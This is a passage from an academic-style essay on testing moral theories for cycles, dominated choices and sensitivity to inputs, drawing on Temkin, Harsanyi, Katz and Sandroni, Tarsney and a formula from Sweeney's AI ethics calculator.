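| C | 4 years | slightly less than in B |
| … | doubles each time | slightly less each time |
| Z | 2²⁵ years (about 34 million) | mild, like a hangnail |

Each life seems worse than the one before, because the pain lasts twice as long and is hardly any milder. Yet A seems worse than Z to many people. Carlson's *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes another version by Rachels, in which the duration grows a hundredfold at each step and reaches 10⁵⁰ years.

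Temkin asks his audiences a similar pair of questions. At one lecture, all of the roughly forty people preferred a pain to a slightly milder one that lasted two, three or five times as long. All but one also preferred a very long life with one extra mosquito bite a month to the same life with two years of torture instead. Temkin estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked give the majority answer to each question.

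His explanation is that different things matter in different comparisons. When two pains are nearly as intense, people multiply intensity by duration. When one pain is torture and the other is an itch, they ask which would do serious damage to a life. Temkin grants that Broome may define "better than" so that it has to be transitive. But he thinks the phrase can also mean that there is most reason to rank one thing above another, and whether that relation is transitive depends on what goodness is like. He used to conclude that it isn't transitive. He now says only that transitivity and the two judgements about pain can't all be true, and that he finds each very hard to give up.

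Nebel argues that people who accept the cycle must also accept something even stranger, that a neutral life is bad. Suppose every life in the series also contains three years of ecstasy, just enough to make A neutral overall. D, with eight years of pain almost as intense as A's, is surely bad. Each later life is worse than the one before it, and anything worse than something bad is also bad, so Z is bad. But A is supposed to be worse than Z, so A must be bad too. This argument doesn't assume transitivity.

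Nebel concludes that at least one of the judgements behind the cycle is false. He tentatively treats the series as a case of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that at some steps in such series, one option is only "almost better" than the other, a relation that can cycle.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks such examples tell us little about morality. In *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, he points out that people's moral judgements vary with their culture, the moment and the wording of the question. Judgements this unreliable would produce many cycles even if moral truth were transitive. Hanson compares them to reports of alien spaceships. If one observer in a million wrongly reports a spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, nobody could learn about the real ones from the reports. He concludes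 that error is the best explanation of any particular cycle.

Hanson's appeal to random error works well for scattered cycles, but random errors should produce cycles in both directions, and Temkin's audiences nearly all lean the same way. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed simple lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern of preference, even after allowing for random error. Random error therefore explains these two results poorly, but neither shows that moral truth contains cycles, because a bias that everyone shares would still be an error. Random error also can't explain cycles in a written rule, since the rule gives the same answer every time.

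### Which theories can cycle

A theory that gives each option one fixed score and ranks options by score can't produce a cycle, because a cycle would require some option's score to be higher than itself. Classical utilitarianism therefore passes without testing. Testing is worthwhile for theories that compare options in pairs, or that let the other available options affect an option's score, as Sweeney's calculator does.

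Limited aggregation is one theory that compares options in pairs. It counts smaller harms against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in size. This is the obvious compromise between two common views. Many people refuse to add up trivial harms until they outweigh a terrible one. Kraut's review of *Rethinking the Good* cites Temkin's example that fifty cases of severe psychosis are worse than almost any number of slight colds. Yet most people would let many serious injuries outweigh one that is somewhat worse.

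Suppose a rescuer can protect only one of several groups, and a smaller harm counts against a larger one only if it is at least a quarter as bad.

| Comparison | Do the smaller harms count? | Totals | Protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm of 100 or ten of 30 | Yes, 30 is more than 25 | 100 against 300 | the ten |
| Ten harms of 30 or a hundred of 9 | Yes, 9 is more than 7.5 | 300 against 900 | the hundred |
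| One harm of 100 or a hundred of 9 | No, 9 is less than 25 | 100 against 0 | the one |

The ten beat the one, the hundred beat the ten, and the one beats the hundred.

Choosing another fraction doesn't prevent cycles. For any fraction t between 0 and 1, take harms of 100, 100t and 100t². Each harm is large enough to count against the next one up, but the smallest is too small to count against the largest, because t² is less than t. The tester can then create a cycle by including enough of each smaller harm to outweigh the group above it. If t is one half, one harm of 100, three of 50 and seven of 25 form a cycle. The rule avoids cycles only if smaller harms always count or never do.

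The author could instead measure every harm against the largest one on the menu. When all three groups are in danger, the harms of 30 count and the harms of 9 don't, so the rescuer protects the ten. But if somebody else protects the one person first, the largest remaining harm is 30, so the harms of 9 now count and the rescuer protects the hundred instead. This breaks the Chernoff condition, because protecting the ten is acceptable on the longer menu but not on the shorter one.

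Temkin attributes cycles to values that change with the comparison. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, shows that they can arise even when values stay fixed, if each option has several scores and the theory combines them in some way other than adding. Suppose a hospital ranks its patients by three principles and lets the majority decide:

| Principle | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
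| Worse injuries | Ann | Bea | Cal |
| Younger | Bea | Cal | Ann |
| Longer wait | Cal | Ann | Bea |

Each principle alone gives a ranking without a cycle. But Ann beats Bea on injuries and waiting, Bea beats Cal on injuries and age, and Cal beats Ann on age and waiting, so following the majority of principles produces a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox of voting, a forerunner of Arrow's theorem, with principles in place of voters.

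Muñoz doesn't recommend majority rule for values, because it ignores how much better one option is than another. He notes that a threshold can also create a cycle, even with only two scores. For example, Temkin once thought a basic fireplace was worth over $800 and a better one was worth more than the extra $300, but that $1,100 was too much for any fireplace.

### Counting the cycles

For a rule that never declares a tie, a tester can count the three-step cycles without looking at every set of three options.

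1. List n options. Include some that differ by small steps and some that are far apart, since many cycles appear only when someone compares the two ends of a series.
2. Give the theory each pair as a menu of two, and record the winner. This takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons.
3. Count each option's wins, w.
4. Calculate the number of cyclic triples: n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ w(w−1)/2.

The first term is the number of ways to pick three options out of n. If three options don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An option with w wins beats both others in w(w−1)/2 triples, so the sum counts the triples without a cycle. Subtracting it from the first term gives the number of triples that form a cycle.

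For example, the rescue could include a fourth group of a thousand people who each face a harm of 3, with the threshold still at a quarter.

| Group | Beats | w | w(w−1)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harm of 100 | the hundred, the thousand | 2 | 1 |
| Ten harms of 30 | the one, the thousand | 2 | 1 |
| A hundred harms of 9 | the ten | 1 | 0 |
| A thousand harms of 3 | the hundred | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting 2 from the four triples leaves two cycles. In the new cycle, the thousand beat the hundred, the hundred beat the ten, and the ten beat the thousand.

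If no three of these options form a cycle, there are no longer cycles among them either. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. A theory that decided every pair by tossing a coin would make about a quarter of all triples cyclic, or about 285 of the 1,140 triples among twenty options. People and language models may answer the same question differently on different days, so counting their cycles requires a method that allows for noise.

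Ties need a separate check. Suppose a rule treats two patients as equally urgent if their severity scores differ by less than 5 points. A patient at 53 ties with patients at 50 and 56, but the patient at 56 beats the one at 50. No strict cycle exists, yet the rule breaks transitivity, because two patients who both tie with a third should tie with each other. Gustafsson shows how to turn such a case into a strict cycle by using chance. Let a card draw decide whom to treat first, and compare three plans:

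| Plan | Red card | Blue card | Green card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 50 | 53 |
| 2 | 50 | 53 | 56 |
| 3 | 53 | 56 | 50 |

Plan 1 is better than plan 2 if the card is red, plan 2 is better than plan 3 if it is green, and plan 3 is better than plan 1 if it is blue. Each pair ties on the other colours. If a plan is better overall whenever it is better on one colour and ties on the rest, the three plans form a cycle.

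A rule can also pass every comparison of two options and still fail with three. Katz and Sandroni (2016), in *The Inevitability and Ubiquity of Cycling in All Feasible Legal Regimes*, imagine a clinic that rates patients on severity, likely benefit and fairness, and treats whoever comes first on the most factors. One patient beats each of the other two when only two arrive. When all three arrive together, each comes first on one factor, so they tie and the doctor may pick a patient who lost in a pair. A tester should therefore also check sets of three or more options.

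### Permissions and the law

Many moral theories, like the law, forbid some options and leave people free to choose among the rest, so they don't always select one option from a pair. Katz and Sandroni represent a legal system as a function that takes two options and returns the lawful ones. They prove that such a system is free of cycles only if it follows a single ranking, always requiring the higher-ranked option and allowing a choice only between options of equal rank. Under any other system, some law-abiding citizen with transitive preferences will choose in a cycle.

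In one example, a writer would rather suffer burns than lose his manuscript, and he is free to make that choice. He would also rather help rob a bank than suffer burns, and the defence of duress allows him to do so if robbers threaten to burn him. If they threaten to destroy the manuscript instead, he has no such defence, so he obeys the law and lets them destroy it. His choices form a cycle because he chooses burns over losing the manuscript, robbery over burns, and losing the manuscript over robbery.

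The title of the paper claims that all feasible legal systems contain cycles. Katz and Sandroni prove the link between cycles and rankings, but they rely on examples to argue that no acceptable legal system follows a single ranking. The examples are persuasive. Suppose the law lets someone choose freely between a benefit to himself worth a million dollars and one worth a dollar. In a system without cycles, the two must rank equally. So if he may expose a stranger to some risk to gain the million, he may also do so to gain the dollar, which no sensible law of negligence would allow.

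They also prove that combining doctrines can create cycles even if each doctrine on its own fits a single ranking. In *The Law-Decision Game*, Feddersen, Katz and Sandroni (2024) find that even the best law a fully rational law-maker can write may lead people to choose in cycles.

The proof about rankings doesn't depend on courts or penalties, so it also applies to moral theories that grant permissions. Classical utilitarianism meets the condition because it leaves people free only when their best options tie. A theory that lets people risk their own lives but limits the risks they may impose on others will usually fail it. To find these cycles, a tester should look for three options x, y and z where the theory permits either option in a choice between x and y or between y and z, but permits only z in a choice between x and z. The triple count can't find these cycles because it counts a free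 choice as a tie.

Katz and Sandroni don't think a cycle is reason enough to abolish a law, but they warn that people can exploit it. Their writer could borrow from a loan shark to pay off the gang threatening his manuscript. If he couldn't repay, the loan shark might threaten to hurt him unless he committed a crime. He would then probably have a defence of duress, and he would have saved his manuscript by committing a crime, which the law would not have let him do directly. In *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (2023), Sandroni and Katz prove that every reasonable legal system is open to schemes that involve no lies and break no law, and that rules against evasion can only partly prevent them.

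## Checking that no dominated option is chosen

One option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. A theory can rank its options without cycles and still recommend a dominated one. For example, the reversed rescue theory recommends keeping the lifeboat in port, although a trip to the dinghy might save three people and would leave nobody worse off.

A tester can compare options across states of the world, levels of value or people. For states and levels, the theory's own ranking of outcomes determines which option counts as better. The reversed theory ranks outcomes with more deaths as better, so it passes those tests, but it fails when the tester compares how each person would fare.

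### States, levels and people

A state of the world is a way things might turn out that the agent cannot influence, such as a coin landing heads. Option X statewise dominates option Y if X's outcome is at least as good as Y's in every state and better in at least one state that might occur. We can test for this by making a table with a row for each option and a column for each state, then comparing the rows column by column.

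Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends the requirement by imagining an adviser who knows the true state and ranks outcomes as the decision-maker does. If X is better than Y in every state, the decision-maker knows the adviser would recommend X, even without knowing the state. He finds the argument much less compelling when X is better in only some states and equally good in the rest, because the adviser might be indifferent.

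The test is misleading when the choice affects which state occurs. Suppose a skipper deciding whether to rescue people on a dinghy uses their drowning and their surviving as the two states. Staying in port saves fuel in either state, so it seems to dominate the rescue, even though the rescue changes their chance of surviving. The skipper should instead use states that the choice can't affect, such as the strength of the current.

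Stochastic dominance compares chances instead of states. X stochastically dominates Y if

- for every level of value v, P(X ≥ v) ≥ P(Y ≥ v), and
- for at least one level v, P(X ≥ v) > P(Y ≥ v),

where P(X ≥ v) is the probability that X yields an outcome at least as good as v. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, illustrates it with two tickets for one coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails.

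| Chance of winning at least | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 1 | 1 |
| $1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Tails ticket is at least as likely as the Heads ticket to reach any given payoff level, and it is more likely to reach $2. It doesn't statewise dominate the Heads ticket, because the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. But it would if we swapped what the Tails ticket pays on heads and tails. Both sides of the coin are equally likely, so the swap shouldn't matter to anyone who cares only about payoffs and their chances. According to Tarsney, no widely discussed theory of how people ought to choose violates stochastic dominance. Prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose, originally allowed violations, and a revised version replaced it largely for that reason.

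Economists call the person-by-person requirement the ex ante (before the outcome is known) Pareto principle. Under this principle, X is better overall than Y if it gives at least one person better prospects and nobody worse ones. The tester calculates each person's expected utility under both options and compares them.

The result can depend on how the tester refers to people. Suppose a plan gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and the alternative gives each of them 4. Bob does worse under the plan. But if the tester lists them as patient 1 and patient 2, without knowing which is which, each patient has an even chance of getting 10 under the plan. That is an expectation of 5, so the plan seems better for everyone. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is incomplete until it specifies how to refer to people. If an option only has to be better for everyone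 under one suitable way of referring to them, the principle turns into a version of utilitarianism. The paper's preferred version requires an option to be better for everyone under every way of referring to them, so the plan doesn't dominate the alternative.

### When two kinds of dominance conflict

Option A gives two people a utility of 5 each for certain. Under option B, a fair coin toss decides which of them gets 12 and which gets 0.

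| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 |
| B | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 | 6 |

Each person has better prospects under B. But suppose the theory gives weight to equality by scoring each outcome as the sum of the square roots of the utilities, so that gains to the worse-off count for more. A then scores about 4.5 and B about 3.5, whichever way the coin lands. Ex ante Pareto requires B and statewise dominance requires A, so a theory that scores outcomes this way must violate one of them.

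The conflict doesn't depend on A being perfectly equal. In *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2018) compare a coin toss that decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9 with a toss that does the same for 64 and 25. The more unequal toss gives each person an expectation of 45 rather than 44.5, but the square roots of the two amounts add up to 12 rather than 13 however the coin lands.

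This depends on the numbers being von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so that an even chance of 12 is better for each person than a certain 5. If the numbers were years of life, many people would rather have the certain 5, and both requirements could favour A.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, argue for following the state-by-state verdict. In their example, two boys, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. One medicine leaves both with considerably impaired sight (a utility of 0.8). Another leaves one boy with excellent sight (1) and the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and nobody can tell in advance which boy will do better. The risky medicine gives each boy an expected utility of 0.825. But if Teresa knew who would lose, her concern for the worse-off boy would lead her to choose the safe medicine. Since she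 would choose it whichever boy that was, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now.

A utilitarian can answer that Teresa is giving both boys worse prospects for the sake of a pattern of outcomes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that we should care about the boys' real interests, and that however things turn out, a fully informed guardian of one of the boys would object to the risky medicine. They accept that their argument doesn't apply when only one person is affected, or when everyone wins or loses together, because full information wouldn't then always favour the same option.

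Public bodies face this choice too. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman modestly outweighed the benefits. Routine screening would have helped women with undiagnosed cancer, who were otherwise likely to end up among the worst off.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that explains why the conflict can't be avoided. It concerns a fixed population and has three premises:

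1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. The social ranking, meaning the theory's ranking of what is better overall, satisfies them too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, it is better overall.

Harsanyi's conclusion is that the value of any lottery L to society is a weighted sum of its values to the people in it:

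W(L) = a₁U₁(L) + a₂U₂(L) + … + aₙUₙ(L) + b

Here W(L) is the expected social utility, Uᵢ(L) is person i's expected utility, b is a constant, and the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. By the Pareto premise, lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities are equally good. So W depends only on the list of people's expected utilities.
2. Tossing a coin between two lotteries gives each person the average of their two expected utilities. Because the social ranking satisfies the axioms, W for the coin toss is also the average of the two values of W. The same holds for other probabilities.
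3. A function that always averages in this way is a weighted sum plus a constant. The strict part of the Pareto premise makes the weights positive.

Leaving out the constant, A is worth 5(a₁ + a₂) and B is worth 6(a₁ + a₂) for our two people. B therefore ranks higher whatever the weights are. Making the weights equal requires a further assumption, such as impartiality.

Giving up some of the axioms for the social ranking may not help. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, derive expected utility for society from statewise dominance together with other assumptions about individuals. Allowing small exceptions to the Pareto premise doesn't help much either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that the result is still close to a weighted sum.

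Sen disputed that the theorem supports utilitarianism, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe how people rank gambles and may not measure how well off they are. Someone who prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 may get less from the second $500 than from the first, or may dislike risk. Mongin and Pivato think the objection leaves the question open, because further assumptions could justify using these utilities to measure welfare. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) criticises a different consequence of the theorem, that society must rank lotteries affecting only one person exactly as that person does, although someone deciding for others might reasonably be more careful.

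The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin and Pivato describe a project that would give Ann 20 and Bob −10 in one state, and the reverse in the other. Each thinks the state in which they gain has a 60% chance, so each expects to gain 8, and both favour the project for opposite reasons. If two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, but agree on at least one comparison, no social ranking can satisfy both the Pareto principle and the standard axioms for choosing when no probabilities are given. A tester can avoid this problem by calculating everyone's expectations from one set of probabilities.

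Fleurbaey describes the drawback of each solution. Utilitarians keep all three premises, but they must ignore how utility is distributed. A theory can instead favor equality between people's expected utilities, but it must then give up statewise dominance. Suppose climate change will either help the far north and south and hurt the tropics, or do the opposite, and both results are much worse than no change. If everyone's expected utility stays the same, this theory implies that the change is harmless, even though it also implies that the outcome will be a disaster whichever result occurs.

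The remaining approach is to score outcomes and give up ex ante Pareto. Adding square roots violates ex ante Pareto in more cases than is needed to favor equality. Suppose option C gives both people 12 or both 0, depending on a coin toss. Everyone prefers C to A, and C can't produce any inequality, yet the sum of square roots ranks it below A. Fleurbaey instead scores each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, the utility that would be just as good overall if everybody had it. With square roots, this is the square of the average root.

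| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected sum of square roots | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| B | 12 and 0 | 0 and 12 | 3.5 | 3 |
| C | 12 and 12 | 0 and 0 | 3.5 | 6 |

This score ranks C above A and A above B, so it overrides people's prospects only where the risk creates inequality. Its drawback is that a verdict about one group can depend on how well off everyone else is, including people who are dead.

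### Diamond's objection

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that the social ranking obeys the axioms. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his objection with two patients who have an equal claim to one kidney. Many people think that tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to one of them outright. But exactly one patient gets the kidney either way, and the outcome is equally good whichever patient gets it. Statewise dominance therefore implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the kidney outright.

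Harsanyi replied that a social planner should meet ordinary standards of rationality. Sen pointed out that the dispute was about whether those standards include the axioms. Harsanyi also argued that both patients had already taken part in a "great lottery of life", in which each might have been born as the other. This seems to me a weak defence of the axioms, because a patient who is denied the kidney without a draw can still complain about the decision the hospital made today.

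Broome replies that the description of the outcomes should include fairness. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" is then better than "Ann gets the kidney without a draw", and choosing the coin toss no longer breaks statewise dominance. Fair procedures then belong on the author's list of relevant features. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the outcomes need careful description, but say that this doesn't settle how to redescribe them, or whether any redescription avoids contradiction. One difficulty is that the axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including one that makes "Ann gets the kidney after a fair draw" certain, even though a draw that Ann is certain to win isn't fair.

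Bradley and Stefánsson prefer to assign value to chances. If a 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney, tossing a coin gives the two patients more total value than giving the kidney to either one outright. This means giving up the standard axioms for individuals as well as for society.

A theory that favours lotteries might recommend tossing the coin again and again, because once it has landed for Ann, giving her the kidney looks the same as giving it to her without a toss. The theory's defenders can prevent this by letting the decision depend on what has already happened, and the tester should check that the written rule does so.

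### Rules that ignore small chances

If a theory maximises expected value, a tiny chance of something enormously good can outweigh everything else. One possible remedy is to ignore any outcome with a probability below some threshold, such as 1%.

Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of causing exactly one of 100 different harms, each with a 0.5% chance and each worse than a mild headache. The rule ignores all the harms because each is unlikely, and rates the drug as no worse than a safe one. Now suppose a second drug causes only a mild headache, in the same cases where the first causes harm. The rule counts the headache, because its chance is 50%, and therefore prefers the first drug. But the first drug is dominated, because the second is never worse and is better half the time.

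The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists this dependence on how we divide up outcomes among several objections to such rules. If outcomes vary continuously, each exact outcome has probability zero, so a simple version of the rule ignores them all. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping neighbouring outcomes before applying the threshold. That would solve the problem in the leaflet case if all 100 harms went into one group, but the author then has to say which outcomes belong together. More sophisticated versions, which ignore the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, are open to money pumps.

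Small chances also add up, both over repeated occasions and across people. Someone who ignores a 0.5% risk on each of 500 independent occasions has about a 92% chance of suffering the harm at least once. Now suppose a policy gives each of 1,000 people a small benefit and a 0.5% risk of death. If each person ignores the risk, the policy looks better for everyone, but we should expect about five deaths. *Discounting Small Probabilities Solves the Intrapersonal Addition Paradox* points out that ex ante Pareto can fail because ignoring small chances for each person may give a different result from ignoring them for the population.

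### Relying on stochastic dominance alone

Tarsney proposes a different response to tiny chances of huge value. On his theory, an option is permissible if and only if no alternative stochastically dominates it. Relabelling harms doesn't change the result of this test, because the test adds together the chances of all outcomes at or above each level of value.

On its own, the theory permits too much. The skipper is more likely to save at least one person by going to the reef, but more likely to save three by going to the dinghy, so neither trip dominates the other. The theory would even let someone choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving a thousand.

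Tarsney's answer is that the skipper's choice affects only a small part of the value in the world, and the skipper is uncertain about the rest. Let R be the value of everything else, measured in lives, and assume that it doesn't depend on the trip. For any total v, going to the dinghy instead of the reef makes a difference in two cases:

- If the trip succeeds and R is at least v − 3 but less than v − 1, it raises the total from below v to v or more.
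- If the trip fails and R is at least v − 1 but less than v, it lowers the total from v or more to below v.

The range in which the dinghy helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. If the dinghy is as likely to succeed as to fail, it therefore dominates as long as R's probability is spread smoothly enough, for example if its density never changes by more than a factor of two within a range of three lives.

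The uncertainty doesn't have to be vast. In Tarsney's example, the distribution puts 95% of the probability within 500 lives of the middle. The dinghy then dominates the reef once its chance of success exceeds about 33.5%, and it has the higher expected value above 33.3%. However, Tarsney's general result requires that the probability of extreme totals not fall too quickly, which rules out an ordinary bell curve.

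It is much harder for a gamble to dominate when its advantage comes from a tiny chance of a huge prize. Tarsney proves that, for any given background uncertainty, there is a probability below which no prize is big enough to make the gamble dominate, so people may decline it. But this cut-off falls as the background uncertainty grows, so someone who is extremely uncertain about the value of the world may have to accept some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed.

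The proposal applies most directly to theories on which the total value in the world matters, and it has the odd consequence that uncertainty about distant events can change what the skipper may do. Where neither option dominates, it permits both, so a decision procedure still needs a way to pick one. The proposal also doesn't settle how to measure value, and the choice between A and B depends on that. B dominates if value is total utility, because it provides 12 for certain against A's 10, but A dominates if value is the sum of square roots.

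### Generating dominated pairs

A program can produce test pairs from any option X whose outcomes are spread over equally likely states:

1. **Statewise.** Copy X and make the outcome worse in one or more states. Use the theory's own ranking to decide what is worse, and check that neither option affects the states.
2. **Stochastic.** Take the worsened copy and shuffle its outcomes among the states. X still stochastically dominates it, though perhaps not statewise.
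3. **Person by person.** Copy X, shuffle each person's utilities among the states separately, and then subtract a little from everyone. Shuffling leaves each person's expectation unchanged, so X gives everyone better prospects. This can turn option C into a slightly worse version of B.
4. **Splitting.** Replace one likely bad outcome with many slightly worse ones, each too improbable to pass any threshold in the theory.
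5. **Background.** Add the same independent gamble to the value of both options. Stochastic dominance survives this, so the verdict should too.
6. **Wording and menus.** Refer to people by name and then by role, and offer each pair both alone and among other options.

Whenever the theory chooses the dominated option, the tester checks whether another kind of dominance favours that choice. If one does, as with A and B, the author has to decide which requirement to give up. If none does, the tester looks for a fault in the rule or in how it was written down.

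## Checking how the verdict responds to changed inputs

A theory can avoid cycles and dominated options and still respond badly when the facts of a case change slightly. Its verdict may move in the wrong direction, or flip when an estimate changes by a hundredth of a percentage point. It may also stay the same no matter how much is at stake. A tester can find these faults by changing the inputs a little at a time and recording the verdict after each change.

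### Moving one quantity at a time

Monotonicity requires that when one morally relevant quantity rises and everything else stays fixed, the verdict may change once but not change back. In the harbour case, under a theory that maximises the expected number saved, the boat should go to the reef while the chance of reaching the dinghy is below 1/3, and to the dinghy once it is higher. If a theory switched back to the reef at 80%, the people on the dinghy would lose the rescue boat because reaching them had become more likely.

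The test has three steps:

1. Pick a quantity from the author's list of relevant features, and ask the author which option it should favour as it rises.
2. Fix everything else and run the theory at many values of that quantity, including the extremes and points just either side of any threshold in the rule.
3. Record every value at which the verdict changes. A change in the wrong direction is a counterexample.

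It can be hard to change one input while keeping everything else fixed. As a patient's injuries get worse, a triage rule may move him up the queue and then, once he is almost certain to die, send him to the back. His chance of benefiting from treatment also fell as his injuries got worse, which explains what looks like a failure. If the tester varies the severity but keeps that chance constant, the rule should no longer send him to the back.

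### A formula for the right to life

Sweeney's ethics calculator includes a preliminary formula for how heavily to weigh a violation of someone's right to life:

w = 1,000,000 × (1 − hc) / (1 + 9,999h)

Here h is the degree to which the person is already "in harm's way", from 0 to 1, and c is their culpability, their share of the responsibility for being there. Someone tied to a railway track in front of a train has an h of 1, because the train will hit them if nobody intervenes. One unit of weight is roughly the value of a typical life, so if this were the only term in the calculation, w would be the number of lives somebody would have to save to justify killing the person.

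| In harm's way (h) | Weight when c is near 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | about 500,000 |
| 0.001 | about 91,000 |
| 0.01 | about 9,900 |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 100 |

The formula passes the monotonicity test, since raising h always lowers the weight and raising c never increases it. Sweeney wanted the weight to respond this way because he thinks people in danger shouldn't shift their bad luck onto a bystander.

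But the formula is far too sensitive to h when h is small. Suppose a program could stop a runaway trolley by dropping a man from a footbridge. If it estimates his h at 0.0001, the formula justifies killing him only if about 500,000 lives are at stake on the track. If it estimates 0.01, about 9,900 are enough. It is hard to imagine what evidence about the man could distinguish these estimates, and Sweeney acknowledged that he had not worked out how to set h. The weight is also only one term in a larger sum, which includes the deaths and the example that the act sets.

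He refined the formula in *Developing a Calculable Conscience for AI* by giving an h of at least 0.001 to anyone whom somebody could endanger. This removes the steepest part of the curve and caps the weight at about 91,000. The post also adds eight levels of blameworthiness for people who endanger others. Ignoring known safety procedures is level 4 and leaves the weight almost unchanged. Being highly distracted is level 5 and cuts the weight to about 3. Premeditated bad intent is level 7 and cuts it to 0.001.

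The weight drops by a factor of about 30,000 between levels 4 and 5. In Sweeney's example, a distracted driver is about to run a red light and hit people who are crossing legally. An AI that can take over the car would swerve it into a barrier and injure the driver to protect four pedestrians, but not to protect one. If the AI is unsure how blameworthy the driver is, it averages the weights according to its confidence in each level. If it is 99% confident in level 5 and 1% confident in level 4, the average is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 91,000, or about 910, so four pedestrians are far too few to justify swerving.

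The post's original rule also had a monotonicity fault. A villain who deliberately imposes more than a 0.1% risk of death on somebody keeps a weight of only 0.001. For smaller risks, the rule multiplied the villain's full weight by a factor that fell from nearly 1 for tiny risks to nearly 0 for risks just under 0.1%. Just below the limit, the villain's weight was therefore lower than 0.001, so somebody who imposed a slightly smaller risk had less protection than somebody who imposed a certain death. Sweeney corrected this on 30 December 2024 by giving the villain the greater of 0.001 and the scaled weight. With the constants from his worked examples, the fault affects only risks between about 0.099998% and 0.1%. A tester who tried every hundredth of a percent would have missed it, so the test includes points just either side of each threshold.

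### Finding the inputs that matter most

Sensitivity analysis can show which of the calculator's parameters most need refining.

The simplest method is to change one input from a baseline case, note how far the result moves, and restore that input before changing the next. This takes few calculations, but it can miss inputs that matter only in combination. In the right-to-life formula, for example, c appears only in the product hc, so changing c has no effect if the baseline h is 0. If h is 1, raising c from 0 to 0.99 cuts the weight from 100 to 1.

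Variance-based analysis, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, changes all the inputs together. The tester gives each input a range and a probability distribution, draws many random combinations, and calculates the output Y for each. Two numbers then describe the influence of an input Xᵢ:

- The first-order index is Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y). It is the share of the variance in Y that comes from Xᵢ alone.
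- The total index is E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y). It also includes the variance that comes from combinations of Xᵢ with other inputs.

If the total index is much larger than the first-order index, the input acts mainly through combinations.

The results depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Take Y as the logarithm of the right-to-life weight, and let c vary evenly between 0 and 1. If h varies between 0.001 and 1, evenly on a logarithmic scale, h accounts for over 99% of the variance in Y. If h varies evenly between 0.9 and 1, c accounts for over 95%. At an h of 0.01, going from blameless to fully culpable lowers the weight by only 1%, so an author who wants culpability to count for people who are only slightly in danger would need to change the formula.

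To study a verdict instead of a weight, the tester can set Y to the gap between the totals of the two best options. A high index is worrying when nobody can measure the input accurately, as with h. In other cases a high index can be appropriate. For example, whether a patient consents to an operation should have a large effect on whether a surgeon may perform it.

### When a poor option changes the winner

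Suppose a hospital ranks patients by how many years of life they would gain and how long they have waited. It rescales each criterion so that the patient with the highest value in the group scores 1 and the patient with the lowest scores 0, then weights years gained at 0.6 and waiting time at 0.4.

| Patient | Years gained | Months waited | Score without Fay | Score with Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
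| Dee | 10 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Eli | 8 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Fay | 2 | 0 | – | 0 |

The rule ranks Dee above Eli when they are the only patients, but it ranks Eli first when Fay joins the list, even though Fay comes last. Fay's low score stretches the scale for years gained, so Eli's two-year disadvantage counts as a quarter of the scale instead of all of it. This rank reversal breaks the Chernoff condition, because the rule chooses Eli from the longer list but not from the shorter one. The hospital can prevent this by using the same scale for every list, such as 0 to 20 years.

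That repair is harder when combining whole moral theories. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that people who are unsure which theory is right should treat the gap between the best and worst available options as equally large under each theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that his rule can value the same trade-off differently from one choice to the next, and so lead to a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than an available alternative. Fixing the scale across all possible options doesn't work for classical utilitarianism, which has no best or worst possible option. Another proposal equalises the variance of the theories' scores, but this requires deciding how much weight to give each possible option.

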